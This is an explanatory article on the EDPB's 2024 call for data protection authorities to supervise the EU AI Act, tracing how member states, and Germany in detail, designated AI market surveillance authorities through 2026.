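# The EDPB's 2024 call for data protection authorities to supervise the EU AI Act

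## What the AI Act left open and what the EDPB asked for in July 2024

On 16 July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Statement 3/2024, which urged governments to have their data protection authorities also supervise artificial intelligence under the EU's AI Act. Data protection authorities are the independent national bodies that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. In most states they also enforce the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers personal data held by police and criminal justice bodies. The EDPB is the EU body in which they sit together with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.

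The statement was non-binding advice. The EU had published the AI Act four days earlier, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act left the choice of supervisor largely to the member states. It restricted that choice most for AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections, but even there governments could choose a body other than the data protection authority, which the EDPB urged them not to do.

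### How the Act is enforced

The Act bases its enforcement on product safety law. The EU already had a general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, under which national authorities check that goods on sale meet EU standards. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* extends that regulation to AI by treating its references to products as references to AI systems. The national authorities, called market surveillance authorities, can demand a provider's documentation and the data used to train and test a high-risk system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system conforms and if tests based on the documents and data have proved insufficient.

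Using existing supervisory structures saves money and time, but it may also bring the wrong habits. In *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) relay the scholar Lilian Edwards's concern that authorities with a product safety background might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. A biased risk score is a different kind of problem from a faulty kettle, and the concern gives some support to the case for a supervisor with a background in rights.

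Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks and which developers build into other products. The 2024 wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, also gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over any AI system built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, later changed this division of responsibility.

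*Article 70*, as published by the European Commission, requires each state to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact for the public, other states and the Commission. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for states to designate their authorities.

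Article 70 sets a fairly ordinary standard of independence, requiring the authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Their staff must collectively understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and personal data protection. Beyond that, governments are free to choose, and the European Commission's text of *Recital 153*, part of the Act's preamble, confirms that they may appoint "any kind of public entity".

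Article 74 then limits this freedom for particular systems. The Act imposes strict duties on systems it calls "high-risk", and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, in which case the authority for that product normally supervises the AI too. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* has eight points, and the rules on who supervises them differ.

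| Annex III point | Area | National supervisor under Article 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biometrics: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | Article 74(8) authority if the use is for law enforcement, borders, justice or democracy; otherwise the state's choice |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure | The state's choice |
| 3 | Education and vocational training | The state's choice |
| 4 | Employment and management of workers | The state's choice |
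| 5 | Essential services and benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls | The state's choice, but normally the financial supervisor where a regulated financial institution uses the system for its financial services |
| 6 | Law enforcement | Article 74(8) authority |
| 7 | Migration, asylum and border control | Article 74(8) authority |
| 8 | Administration of justice and democratic processes | Article 74(8) authority |

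Biometrics is the awkward entry because whether Article 74(8) applies depends on what the system is used for. It covers a face recognition system that police use to find suspects, but not the same software used by a stadium operator, if the law permits that use at all.

### The choice in Article 74(8)

For the systems marked in the table, a state must designate either a data protection authority competent under the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive, or any other authority designated under the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of that Directive. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou describe the designation of data protection authorities as mandatory for these systems, which is stronger than the wording supports. The Act requires a standard of independence, and designating a data protection authority is one way to meet it.

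The Law Enforcement Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets a demanding standard of independence. Article 41 requires each member state to have one or more independent public authorities to monitor the directive's application. Article 42 requires these authorities to have "complete independence". The members who head an authority may not seek or take instructions from anybody, and must stay free of direct or indirect outside influence. The authority picks its own staff, who answer only to its members. The state must provide the people, money, premises and equipment the authority needs, as well as a separate public budget, and may audit its spending only in ways that don't affect its independence.

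Under Article 43, parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent appointing body may choose the members, by a transparent procedure. Members need qualifications and experience, "in particular" in the protection of personal data. They can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the post. Article 44 requires the state to set all this out in law, along with terms of at least four years (some of the first appointments could be shorter) and rules on reappointment and conflicting occupations. Members and staff are also bound by professional secrecy, both during and after their time in office.

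Article 70 is weaker by comparison. It sets no minimum term, gives no protection from dismissal and does not explicitly ban instructions. A department of an interior ministry could hardly meet the conditions in Article 74(8), because its staff answer to a minister. The answer is less clear for an independent regulator from another field. It may have a secure budget and a head with a fixed term, but the Directive also requires experience in data protection. Article 74(8) does not settle whether such a regulator could meet the conditions for its AI work alone while taking ministerial instructions on the rest.

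The appointed authority has considerable powers. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 159*, the authority for biometric systems in these fields should have access to all the personal data that such a system processes and all the information it needs for its work. Zenner (2024) notes in *The AI Act* that when a high-risk system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the Article 74(8) authority can also act as the notified body, which assesses a system before its first use, in the conformity procedure of Annex VII. The same authority may therefore have to approve a police system and later investigate it. Market surveillance may not, however, interfere with judges when they act as judges.

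A state could name its general AI supervisor in 2025 and leave the sensitive Article 74(8) designation until later. Zenner found no separate deadline for that designation and concluded that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applied, a year after the date for Article 70. The strict duties for Annex III systems apply later still, from 2 December 2027, according to the amended version in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

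### What the data protection authorities had wanted in 2021

The EDPB had initially asked for more. Within two months of the Commission proposing the Act on 21 April 2021, the EDPB and the EDPS recommended in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) that data protection authorities become the national supervisors of the whole law, not just for police or border systems. They argued that these authorities were already enforcing data protection law against AI systems and that most systems within the Act's scope would involve personal data. A single supervisor would also spare companies from facing two regulators over the same processing and make contradictory decisions less likely.

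The EDPB and EDPS were more concerned about independence. The draft did not require the national supervisors to be independent. For police AI, it mentioned data protection authorities only as market surveillance bodies, and only as an alternative to others. The alternatives, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain, were bodies that already supervised law enforcement and border management. The EDPB and EDPS held that this arrangement fell short of the independent control that the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require for rules on personal data.

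Parliament and the Council of member states both removed that option during the negotiations. The final text still allows an alternative to the data protection authority, but the alternative must now satisfy the Directive's conditions. The EDPB therefore got most of what it had asked for on independence in this field, but the Act does not reserve the supervisory role for data protection authorities.

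In 2021 the EDPB and EDPS objected that data protection authorities would have to report to the Commission once they became market surveillance authorities, which seemed to them incompatible with independence. Article 74(2) of the final Act still requires market surveillance authorities to report every year on prohibited practices and on anything of interest for competition law. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou leave open whether the new text met the earlier concerns, since a data protection authority acting "only" as a market surveillance authority might lack the independence that the Charter requires for data protection supervision.

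### What Statement 3/2024 recommended

By July 2024 the text of the AI Act was final, and the EDPB addressed the governments that would apply it. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald gives the broadest summary in *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*. The data protection blogger poklaszlo (2024) quotes the two central points in *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level*.

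The EDPB's main recommendation was that states designate their data protection authorities to supervise all the Article 74(8) systems. The Act allowed this but did not require it, as the legislators had deliberately left governments a choice. The EDPB was in effect asking governments to give up the other option.

The EDPB's reasons mainly concerned data protection authorities' experience. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal briefings, quotes the claim that these authorities are proving "indispensable actors" in the safe and rights-oriented use of AI, and reports that they already have many of the skills on the Article 70 list, such as data computing and data security. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* highlights a similar point about their experience with the effects of AI on fundamental rights. The other reason was that data protection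 law applies at every stage in the life of an AI system that processes personal data, so a data protection authority will examine many of these systems whatever the government decides. The EDPB wanted data protection law and the AI Act read as complementary.

The overlap argument seems the stronger of the two. If a police force buys a system that predicts reoffending, the data protection authority has to examine its use of personal data anyway, and a separate AI supervisor would request many of the same documents. The argument from experience is weaker because, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note, data protection authorities already struggle to keep up with their work and have so far done little to enforce the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the field where the EDPB most wanted them appointed. They doubt that the authorities will have the capacity for the new work unless states give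 them more money and staff.

Independence, the main theme of 2021, had by then become a weaker argument for data protection authorities specifically, because any other body must meet the same conditions. Data protection authorities still have a practical advantage, since they already have the legal guarantees of independence, while a government that prefers another body must first write them into law.

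The EDPB also recommended that states "consider" appointing data protection authorities for the other high-risk systems in Annex III, particularly in sectors where the systems are likely to affect people's rights over their personal data, and that governments take the national data protection authority's views into account. Article 74 does not require this. As Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou read it, the Article gives data protection authorities no role for these systems, not even a right to be consulted. A state may still appoint them, because it may appoint any public entity. The EDPB made an exception for sectors where the Act prescribes the supervisor, and gave finance as an example. Even in finance, Article 74(7) lets a state name another authority if the state ensures coordination.

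The AI Act limits a government's choice of supervisor more for some high-risk systems than for others. An immigration office might use AI to judge whether an asylum seeker's account is plausible. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of worked examples, treats a system that gives the examiner such credibility signals as high-risk under point 7 of Annex III. Article 74(8) therefore requires the government to choose either its data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. (A chatbot that only helps applicants find the right form would not be high-risk.) An AI system that a company uses to filter job applications is also high-risk, under point 4, and it sorts named people by their personal data, with serious consequences for them. But the government may assign its supervision to a labour inspectorate, a digital agency or a telecoms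 regulator, as long as the body meets the looser requirements of Article 70. Here the EDPB could only ask the government to consider the data protection authority. In both cases the GDPR still applies, and the data protection authority keeps its powers under that law.

Article 70 requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The EDPB reasoned that data protection authorities, once designated as market surveillance authorities, should therefore take this role, which would give the public and other states a unified approach across sectors. That conclusion does not follow from the Article, because a state with several market surveillance authorities can choose any of them and might sensibly prefer the one with the widest remit. If the data protection authority supervises only police and border systems, a manufacturer with a question about a medical device would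 be contacting the wrong authority. The proposal makes most sense in a state that also follows the EDPB's advice on the rest of Annex III. The EDPB did accept that a different body could represent the state on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their application of the Act.

The EDPB's recommendation on cooperation stayed much closer to the law. Article 74(10) already obliges states to facilitate coordination between market surveillance authorities and other regulators whose work bears on Annex III systems. The EDPB asked for clear procedures for this coordination, covering the regulators of product safety, competition, digital and media services, financial services and consumer protection. McCann FitzGerald report that it relied on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, which the Court of Justice had applied to regulators in a case about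 Meta. The EDPB wanted to prevent two authorities from reaching inconsistent decisions about the same system. This recommendation would matter most in a state that ignored the others, because separate bodies would supervise AI and personal data there.

The last request concerned general-purpose models and was directed more at Brussels than at national capitals. The EDPB argued that whenever such a model or system involves personal data, it may fall within the remit of a national data protection authority, or of the EDPS where an EU institution is responsible. It said these authorities "cannot but be properly involved" when data protection questions arise in the supervision of the model or system. As a statement about the GDPR, this is hard to dispute, since the AI Office's role under the AI Act does not displace data protection law. Mondaq reports that the EDPB asked for appropriate cooperation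 between the AI Office and the data protection authorities, including the EDPB itself. The details of that cooperation had still to be worked out.

### The exchange with the Commission

The Commission replied in a letter of 29 August 2024, sent at the request of its President, Ursula von der Leyen. The letter seems to have been cooperative, judging by the EDPB's answer, *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement* (Talus, 2024). Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, sent that answer to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, on 6 November and welcomed the interest in working with the EDPB on a coordinated approach.

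Most of Talus's letter is about practical cooperation. She invited Sioli to the EDPB's plenary meeting in early December, and the AI Office to a technical meeting on 21 November about an opinion on AI models that the EDPB had to adopt by 23 December. She offered to present that opinion to the Artificial Intelligence Board in the first half of 2025. She also said that the EDPB had begun work on guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and supported setting up proper mechanisms for cooperation between the EDPB, the AI Office and the Board.

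Talus said little about the appointment of national supervisors. She drew attention to the need to take "due account" of the requirements of Article 74(8) for high-risk systems, and referred back to the statement. She did not press the request for data protection authorities to supervise the other systems in Annex III or to serve as the single point of contact. The AI Office could not have granted either role, because governments choose their own authorities and only notify the Commission. But the Commission can act against a state that breaks EU law, which may be why she reminded it of the one part of the request that rested on a binding rule.

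## Which authorities the member states chose, 2024 to 2026

Governments had just over a year from the EDPB's statement to choose their supervisors, and most missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Pinto found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) that ten days before the deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not publicly named their authorities, and 21 had not sent their parliaments a bill to appoint them. Only Denmark and Lithuania completed the legal steps in time.

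The delays had fairly ordinary causes. In France, officials reportedly spent months arguing over which authority should supervise what. Pinto cites a report by the French news service Contexte that the deadlock was over critical infrastructure and democratic processes. Article 74(8) requires an independent supervisor for the second of these. Luxembourg's government had introduced its bill months before the deadline, but parliament did not finish examining it in time. In Germany, an early election in 2025 slowed work on new laws.

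Cullen International's *EU AI Act implementation* (2025), a survey of 18 EU countries, found in September that only a few had designated their authorities. Late designation leaves an authority less time to recruit and reorganise, and companies don't know whom to approach. Digital rights groups asked the European Commission to press the governments. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against a state that missed the deadline. The procedure starts with a letter of formal notice and can end in the EU's Court of Justice. It is uncertain whether the Commission has opened one over these appointments.

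### The count in 2026

Progress remained slow after the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The eight were Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission marked the last three as awaiting final national adoption. Of the eight, only Luxembourg had put forward its data protection authority.

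That list understates member states' progress. It omits Denmark, whose law naming a single point of contact had been in force since August 2025, and shows Slovenia as pending, although its law took effect in November 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps a fuller tracker based on national laws and announcements. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a bill or an announcement, or had designated only one of the two. Six had designated no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

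This seems to be the latest count, and the number of states that have finished has probably risen since. Several bills were already well advanced at the time. Germany's cabinet had adopted one in February that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, the main AI supervisor. The lower house of Poland's parliament had passed another a few days before the count. Member states compared their experiences of market surveillance at the European Artificial Intelligence Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

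Other published totals measure different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway in September 2026. But it lists a central supervisor for Austria and Belgium, and the June tracker shows that neither had appointed one, so the 41 may include bodies that governments only expect to use. The law firm CMS gives a far larger total in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, and also concludes that every state met its duty to notify the Commission. CMS counts bodies such as Greece's recycling agency, which suggests that its total consists largely of existing product inspectors. A state can list many such inspectors without having decided who will supervise AI in hiring or policing.

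### What role the data protection authorities received

Eighteen states had at least a plan that made the data protection authority's role reasonably clear. The table shows the position in June 2026, except for Ireland, where a new law took effect in July.

| State | Role of the data protection authority | Lead authority or single point of contact | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Lead authority | National Commission for Data Protection | Bill, December 2024 |
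| Netherlands | Joint coordinator | Data Protection Authority and State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure; the Inspectorate is the contact | Draft, April 2026 |
| Denmark | One of several | Agency for Digital Government | Law, in force August 2025 |
| Malta | One of several | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Designated |
| Finland | One of several* | Transport and Communications Agency | Law, in force January 2026 |
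| Ireland | One of several* | AI Office of Ireland | Regulations of 2025; law in force July 2026 |
| Slovenia | One of several* | Agency for Communication Networks and Services | Law, in force November 2025 |
| France | One of several | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control | Draft |
| Spain | One of several* | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency | Agency created 2023; draft law |
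| Slovakia | One of several | Office for Digital Integrity | Draft |
| Latvia | One of several* | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Ministry's plan |
| Cyprus | Disputed | Commissioner of Communications | Designated |
| Italy | None* | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law, in force October 2025 |
| Lithuania | None* | Communications Regulatory Authority | Designated by August 2025 |
| Hungary | None listed | Minister for Enterprise Development | Decree of 2025 |
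| Czech Republic | None* | Telecommunication Office | Draft |
| Poland | None* | Commission on Development and Safety of AI (new) | Bill, passed by lower house June 2026 |
| Germany | None in the 2025 draft | Federal Network Agency | Cabinet draft, February 2026 |

An asterisk marks a role based on Pinto's July 2025 reading of the plans. A later law may have changed that role. The role of Cyprus's data protection authority is disputed. Pinto counts it among the supervisors, while the Future of Life Institute describes a fully centralised model under the Commissioner of Communications.

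Pinto concluded that states had partly followed the EDPB, because nine of the 14 plans available in July 2025 made the data protection authority a market surveillance authority. A safer count is seven, leaving out Cyprus and Bulgaria. Bulgaria's plan came from a minor party in parliament, and the government had still appointed nobody a year later. France, Malta and Slovakia have since joined the other seven, so a supporting role for the data protection authority is common.

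Leading roles are much rarer. None of the nine states that had finished by June 2026 put its data protection authority in charge. Only Luxembourg's government had proposed doing so, and its bill was still pending.

Communications regulators were by far the most common choice, with eleven of the 27 member states having chosen, proposed or being expected to choose one. Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania and Slovenia had given one the leading or coordinating role by June 2026. The Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania and Sweden had proposed to, and Austria and Belgium were expected to. Most of the other states chose a digital agency, a consumer protection body or a new body for AI.

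### The case for sector and telecoms regulators

CMS argues that market surveillance of AI "cannot belong to a single authority in all cases". AI is turning up in every sector, so a regulator can no longer supervise a bank, an insurer or a lift manufacturer without also supervising the AI it uses or sells. If a central bank already checks how a lender measures risk, a second authority that checks only the lender's AI would examine the same decisions with less knowledge of banking. The Act itself makes the existing supervisor the default for regulated products and financial institutions.

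Using an existing regulator of any kind also has practical advantages. Pinto notes that such a body has experience of enforcing EU law and that companies often know it already, while a new one needs time to organise itself. This probably explains much of the appeal of communications regulators, which already deal with technical rules and large technology companies. A new body, however, can build its structure around the AI Act from the start.

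Data protection authorities are also existing bodies, so the practical argument does not count against them. The spread of AI across sectors does not settle the matter either, because personal data is also in every sector and, as CMS itself observes, most states manage with a single data protection authority. A bank answers to that authority for its customers' data and to the financial supervisor for its solvency, and a state could divide AI supervision in a similar way.

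The case for sector regulators is strongest in machinery, medical devices and banking, and weakest in policing and migration. Banks have independent supervisors who know banking. The comparable bodies for police and border forces are often ministries or inspectorates close to them, which could hardly meet the conditions of Article 74(8). Recruitment software and exam grading fall in between, because a labour or education authority knows the setting but may have little experience assessing software.

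CMS concedes that having many supervisors also has drawbacks. Authorities in different states and sectors may interpret the same rule differently, and CMS doubts that most of them could understand a system's source code, which the Act sometimes lets them demand. Article 81 partly addresses disagreements between states. If one authority acts against a system and notifies the others, another state's authority or the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. This does little to resolve disagreements between regulators in the same state, who depend on their government's arrangements for coordination.

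Pinto suggests that member states may also have left data protection authorities out because they lacked trust in them. The evidence comes mainly from Germany, where the government's draft gave reasons for its choice. It does not establish the same motive in Lithuania or the Czech Republic, which may have chosen their communications regulators simply for convenience.

### Luxembourg and the Netherlands

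Luxembourg's bill comes closest to what the EDPB asked for. The government introduced it in December 2024, five months after the statement. The bill would make the National Commission for Data Protection both the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Pinto found no other state that had given its data protection authority both roles. Companies and the public would deal with the same body on personal data and most AI questions.

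The bill names three other bodies as notifying authorities: the accreditation office, the medicines agency and the Government Commissioner for Data Protection to the State. Despite its name, the last of these is separate from the National Commission for Data Protection. The accreditation office and the medicines agency are sensible choices, since approving a testing laboratory has little to do with privacy. None of the 14 plans that Pinto examined made a data protection authority a notifying authority.

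Under the Dutch draft of April 2026, ten sectoral authorities would each act as market surveillance authority and notifying authority in their own field. They include the Data Protection Authority, the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure, the central bank and the Financial Markets Authority. The Data Protection Authority and the Inspectorate would coordinate the group, and the Inspectorate would be the single point of contact. Cabas Arráiz classes the Netherlands as a centralised model under the Data Protection Authority, which is hard to reconcile with a draft that involves ten authorities.

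The two coordinators had already published joint recommendations for an integrated approach to AI supervision. The draft therefore does not look like a defeat for the Dutch Data Protection Authority, even though another body would deal with the Commission and foreign regulators. Joint coordination could provide much of the unified approach that the EDPB wanted, if the two bodies agree. Companies will want to know whose view prevails if the two disagree about a system that raises both technical and privacy questions.

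### Ireland and Italy

In regulations made in 2025, Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and four bodies, two of them ministers, as notifying authorities. The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment served as the single point of contact for the time being. In the plans that Pinto examined, the Data Protection Commission was one of the market surveillance authorities.

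McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* reports that Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act came into operation on 31 July 2026 and that the new AI Office of Ireland took over as single point of contact, giving the country a permanent coordinator. The government amended the list of market surveillance authorities the same day. The AI Office must also develop a consistent framework for applying the rules, promote innovation and give the other authorities access to technical expertise.

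That last task deals with a real weakness of the sector model. A small regulator may understand its industry well and still be unable to assess a machine learning system. Fifteen regulators cannot all hire the same scarce specialists, and a shared office can lend them out. The Data Protection Commission could have housed such a team, but the duty to promote AI would have sat awkwardly beside its role as a watchdog. (The same duty may prove awkward for the AI Office, since it also represents the regulators.)

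On Pinto's reading of the plans, Italy gave its data protection authority no role in market surveillance. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October that year, makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. CMS notes that the law also mentions the central bank, the securities regulator and the insurance supervisor. The Future of Life Institute calls Italy the first EU state to pass a national law implementing the Act, although Denmark's law took effect two months before Italy's.

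A cybersecurity agency knows how attackers manipulate software, which is useful because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. But it may not notice when a secure system discriminates, for example by ranking benefit claimants in a way that treats one group unfairly. The Italian data protection authority can still act under the GDPR when such a system uses personal data, but then two authorities are investigating the same system under different laws, which the EDPB had hoped to prevent.

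### The laws still pending in June 2026

The French government's draft scheme would give its data protection authority, the CNIL, a large role but not the lead. The CNIL had publicly supported the EDPB's position. According to Pinto, the scheme would put the CNIL in charge of 15 areas of AI use, as one of 17 market surveillance authorities that often share responsibility for the same area. The consumer protection directorate would coordinate the authorities and act as the single point of contact. The CNIL may end up doing more supervision than some lead authorities in other countries, but the scheme was still a proposal in June 2026.

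Poland's data protection authority also backed the EDPB, but the government's bill would instead create a Commission on Development and Safety of AI to serve as market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The lower house adopted the bill on 11 June 2026 and sent it to the upper house. Spain had created an AI agency in 2023, before the Act was final, but its law dividing the work between that agency and other regulators was still a draft in June 2026. Greece had not appointed an authority, and a first draft of its law was due that month.

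### Denmark's gap

Denmark was one of the two states that met the deadline, but a year later it had nobody to enforce part of the Act. Law 467, in force since 2 August 2025, made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating market surveillance authority, notifying authority and single point of contact. It also named the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration as market surveillance authorities.

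The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must now make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must label them. Denmark's digital affairs ministry admitted that it was still working on appointing supervisors for these rules, the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government's second bill to set up the supervision lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The ministry expected to reintroduce it as early as possible in the next parliamentary year.

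The most likely explanation is that the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that already applied, mainly the bans on certain AI practices, which had applied since February 2025. If so, the Data Protection Authority was a supervisor in August 2026, but not for chatbots or deepfakes.

Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, objected that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to lodge a complaint. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry also objected, saying that companies could not postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed an authority to advise them. The June tracker lists Denmark as finished, so even the nine completed states may have appointed supervisors for only part of the law.

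### Who would supervise police, border and court systems

A state's choice of lead authority may not show who will supervise the systems in Article 74(8), which the EDPB cared about most. A state may put a telecoms regulator in charge and still give police AI to its data protection authority. Spain's draft seems to allow such a split. CMS reports that the Spanish AI agency would supervise the systems in points 1 to 5 of Annex III, the transparency rules and most of the bans. Law enforcement, migration and justice, in points 6 to 8, would go to other authorities, and Pinto lists the Spanish data protection authority among the planned supervisors.

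The split makes sense because the Spanish agency belongs to the ministry for digital transformation and would have difficulty meeting the Law Enforcement Directive's standard of complete independence. Biometrics, in point 1, needs more care because Spain would have to take police uses away from the agency or give it stronger guarantees.

Denmark chose the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration, which suggests a similar division, presumably with the Court Administration responsible for AI in the courts. Slovakia's draft gives sectoral tasks to its data protection office and to the Ministry of Justice. If the ministry's tasks include supervising AI that judges use, the draft has a problem, because a ministry takes instructions from a member of the government.

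Hungary's position is the most doubtful because its decree names only a government minister as the market surveillance authority. A minister could hardly be free of outside influence, as the Directive requires, so either the decree does not cover Article 74(8) systems or it conflicts with the Act. Hungary could fix this by appointing a second body, and on Zenner's reading of the Act it had until 2 August 2026 to do so. Italy's cybersecurity agency could lawfully supervise police AI, but only if the agency and its leaders meet the Directive's conditions on independence and experience.

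## Germany's dispute over who supervises police, border and court AI, 2025 to 2026

In July 2026 Germany put the Article 74(8) systems under a new three-member chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, rejecting the EDPB's main request, at least for federal bodies. German data protection authorities had opposed the plan since September 2025. The government kept the chamber but dropped a second plan they had also opposed, under which the agency would have supervised AI used by the sixteen federal states. Each state can still choose its data protection authority for that work.

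### From the ministry's draft to the law in force

By early September 2025, the federal digital ministry's draft law to implement the AI Act was circulating. The data protection authorities of the federal states (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) sharply criticised it on 4 September in a press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of the state authorities and the federal data protection commissioner, followed on 10 October with a longer opinion, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

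The ministry relied on the federation's constitutional power to legislate on the economy. The joint conference replied in that opinion that this power cannot cover a state police force or school authority that builds or uses AI for its own purposes, because it takes no part in any market. Policing and schools are state responsibilities, and the agency would have to deal with state police law in detail to check a state force's face recognition.

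The cabinet adopted a revised draft on 11 February 2026, according to *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a statement from the digital industry association Bitkom. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), went to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 9 March. It kept the chamber but removed state bodies from the agency's remit, because the states have their own statehood and no federal authority may supervise them. The critics had made a similar argument.

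A Bundestag committee heard experts on the bill on 23 March. It later adapted the bill to the Digital Omnibus and added a federal-state committee on AI, according to a Bundestag document. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. The AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. The law passed the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, in July. Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed.

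The federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) published the final text, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, on 28 July 2026. Its main part, known as the KI-MIG, took effect the next day, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities.

### Who supervises what

Section 2(1) of the KI-MIG makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority except where the law names another body, and these exceptions are large. Existing product authorities supervise AI in the products they already check, and the financial supervisor BaFin supervises most AI in regulated finance. Authorities under state law supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. If the agency suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can enforce anything, and the ministry takes over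 the case if the two don't agree in time.

Section 2(5) sets up the AI market surveillance chamber for the Article 74(8) systems. The agency's president chairs the chamber, the vice-presidents are its other members, and they decide by simple majority. Under section 4, the chamber is completely independent, may not seek or take instructions, and must report to the Bundestag every year. Section 2(6) makes an exception for public bodies of the states, whose AI is supervised by authorities named in state law.

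Suppose a company sells a program that compares camera images with photographs of wanted people. The federal police, who guard borders and railway stations, and a state police force both buy it.

The chamber supervises the federal police's use of the program. It has the usual powers of a market surveillance authority, except that section 17(2) bars it from fining public authorities. Before it acts on a breach, it must inform the ministry that oversees the force and give the ministry time to comment. A supervisor may skip that step in an emergency with most public bodies, but section 9(3) does not allow this for law enforcement. The chamber may not examine whether a particular search met the Act's conditions for ordering it because, according to the government, courts can already review such decisions. The federal data protection commissioner continues to supervise how the federal police handle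 personal data in the program.

State law determines which body supervises the state police force's use of AI. If the state names its data protection authority, the force answers to one body under both the AI Act and data protection law. Any other body the state chooses must meet the same standard of independence as the chamber, as the federal government notes in its explanation of the bill.

Section 2(6) covers state bodies that supply or use AI but does not mention private companies that sell to them, so the chamber probably remains responsible for the program's manufacturer. The chamber might then accept the program while a state's authority objects to how it performs in that state's police stations. The new federal-state committee could help settle such a conflict, and the agency's coordination centre has the task of working towards uniform answers, but neither can impose an answer.

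The KI-MIG sets no deadline for the states to name their authorities, but on Zenner's reading, the AI Act's deadline passed four days after the German law took effect.

### The case for the Federal Network Agency

The government had considered giving the Article 74(8) systems to the federal data protection commissioner. It rejected this for three reasons.

Few people can test AI systems, so two authorities would compete for the same specialists, and each would have to build its own expertise. This is a serious point because much of the technical work is the same across fields. Someone who can check the training data used for a recruitment system can probably check the training data used for a system that predicts reoffending.

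The government also feared that two authorities would interpret the Act differently. The strict duties on documentation, data quality and accuracy are the same for a police system as for an exam-grading system, and a company that sells both would want them interpreted consistently. The government argued that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, while the Act also aims to create uniform market rules and legal certainty. Its third reason was that divided powers leave companies and public bodies unsure whom to contact.

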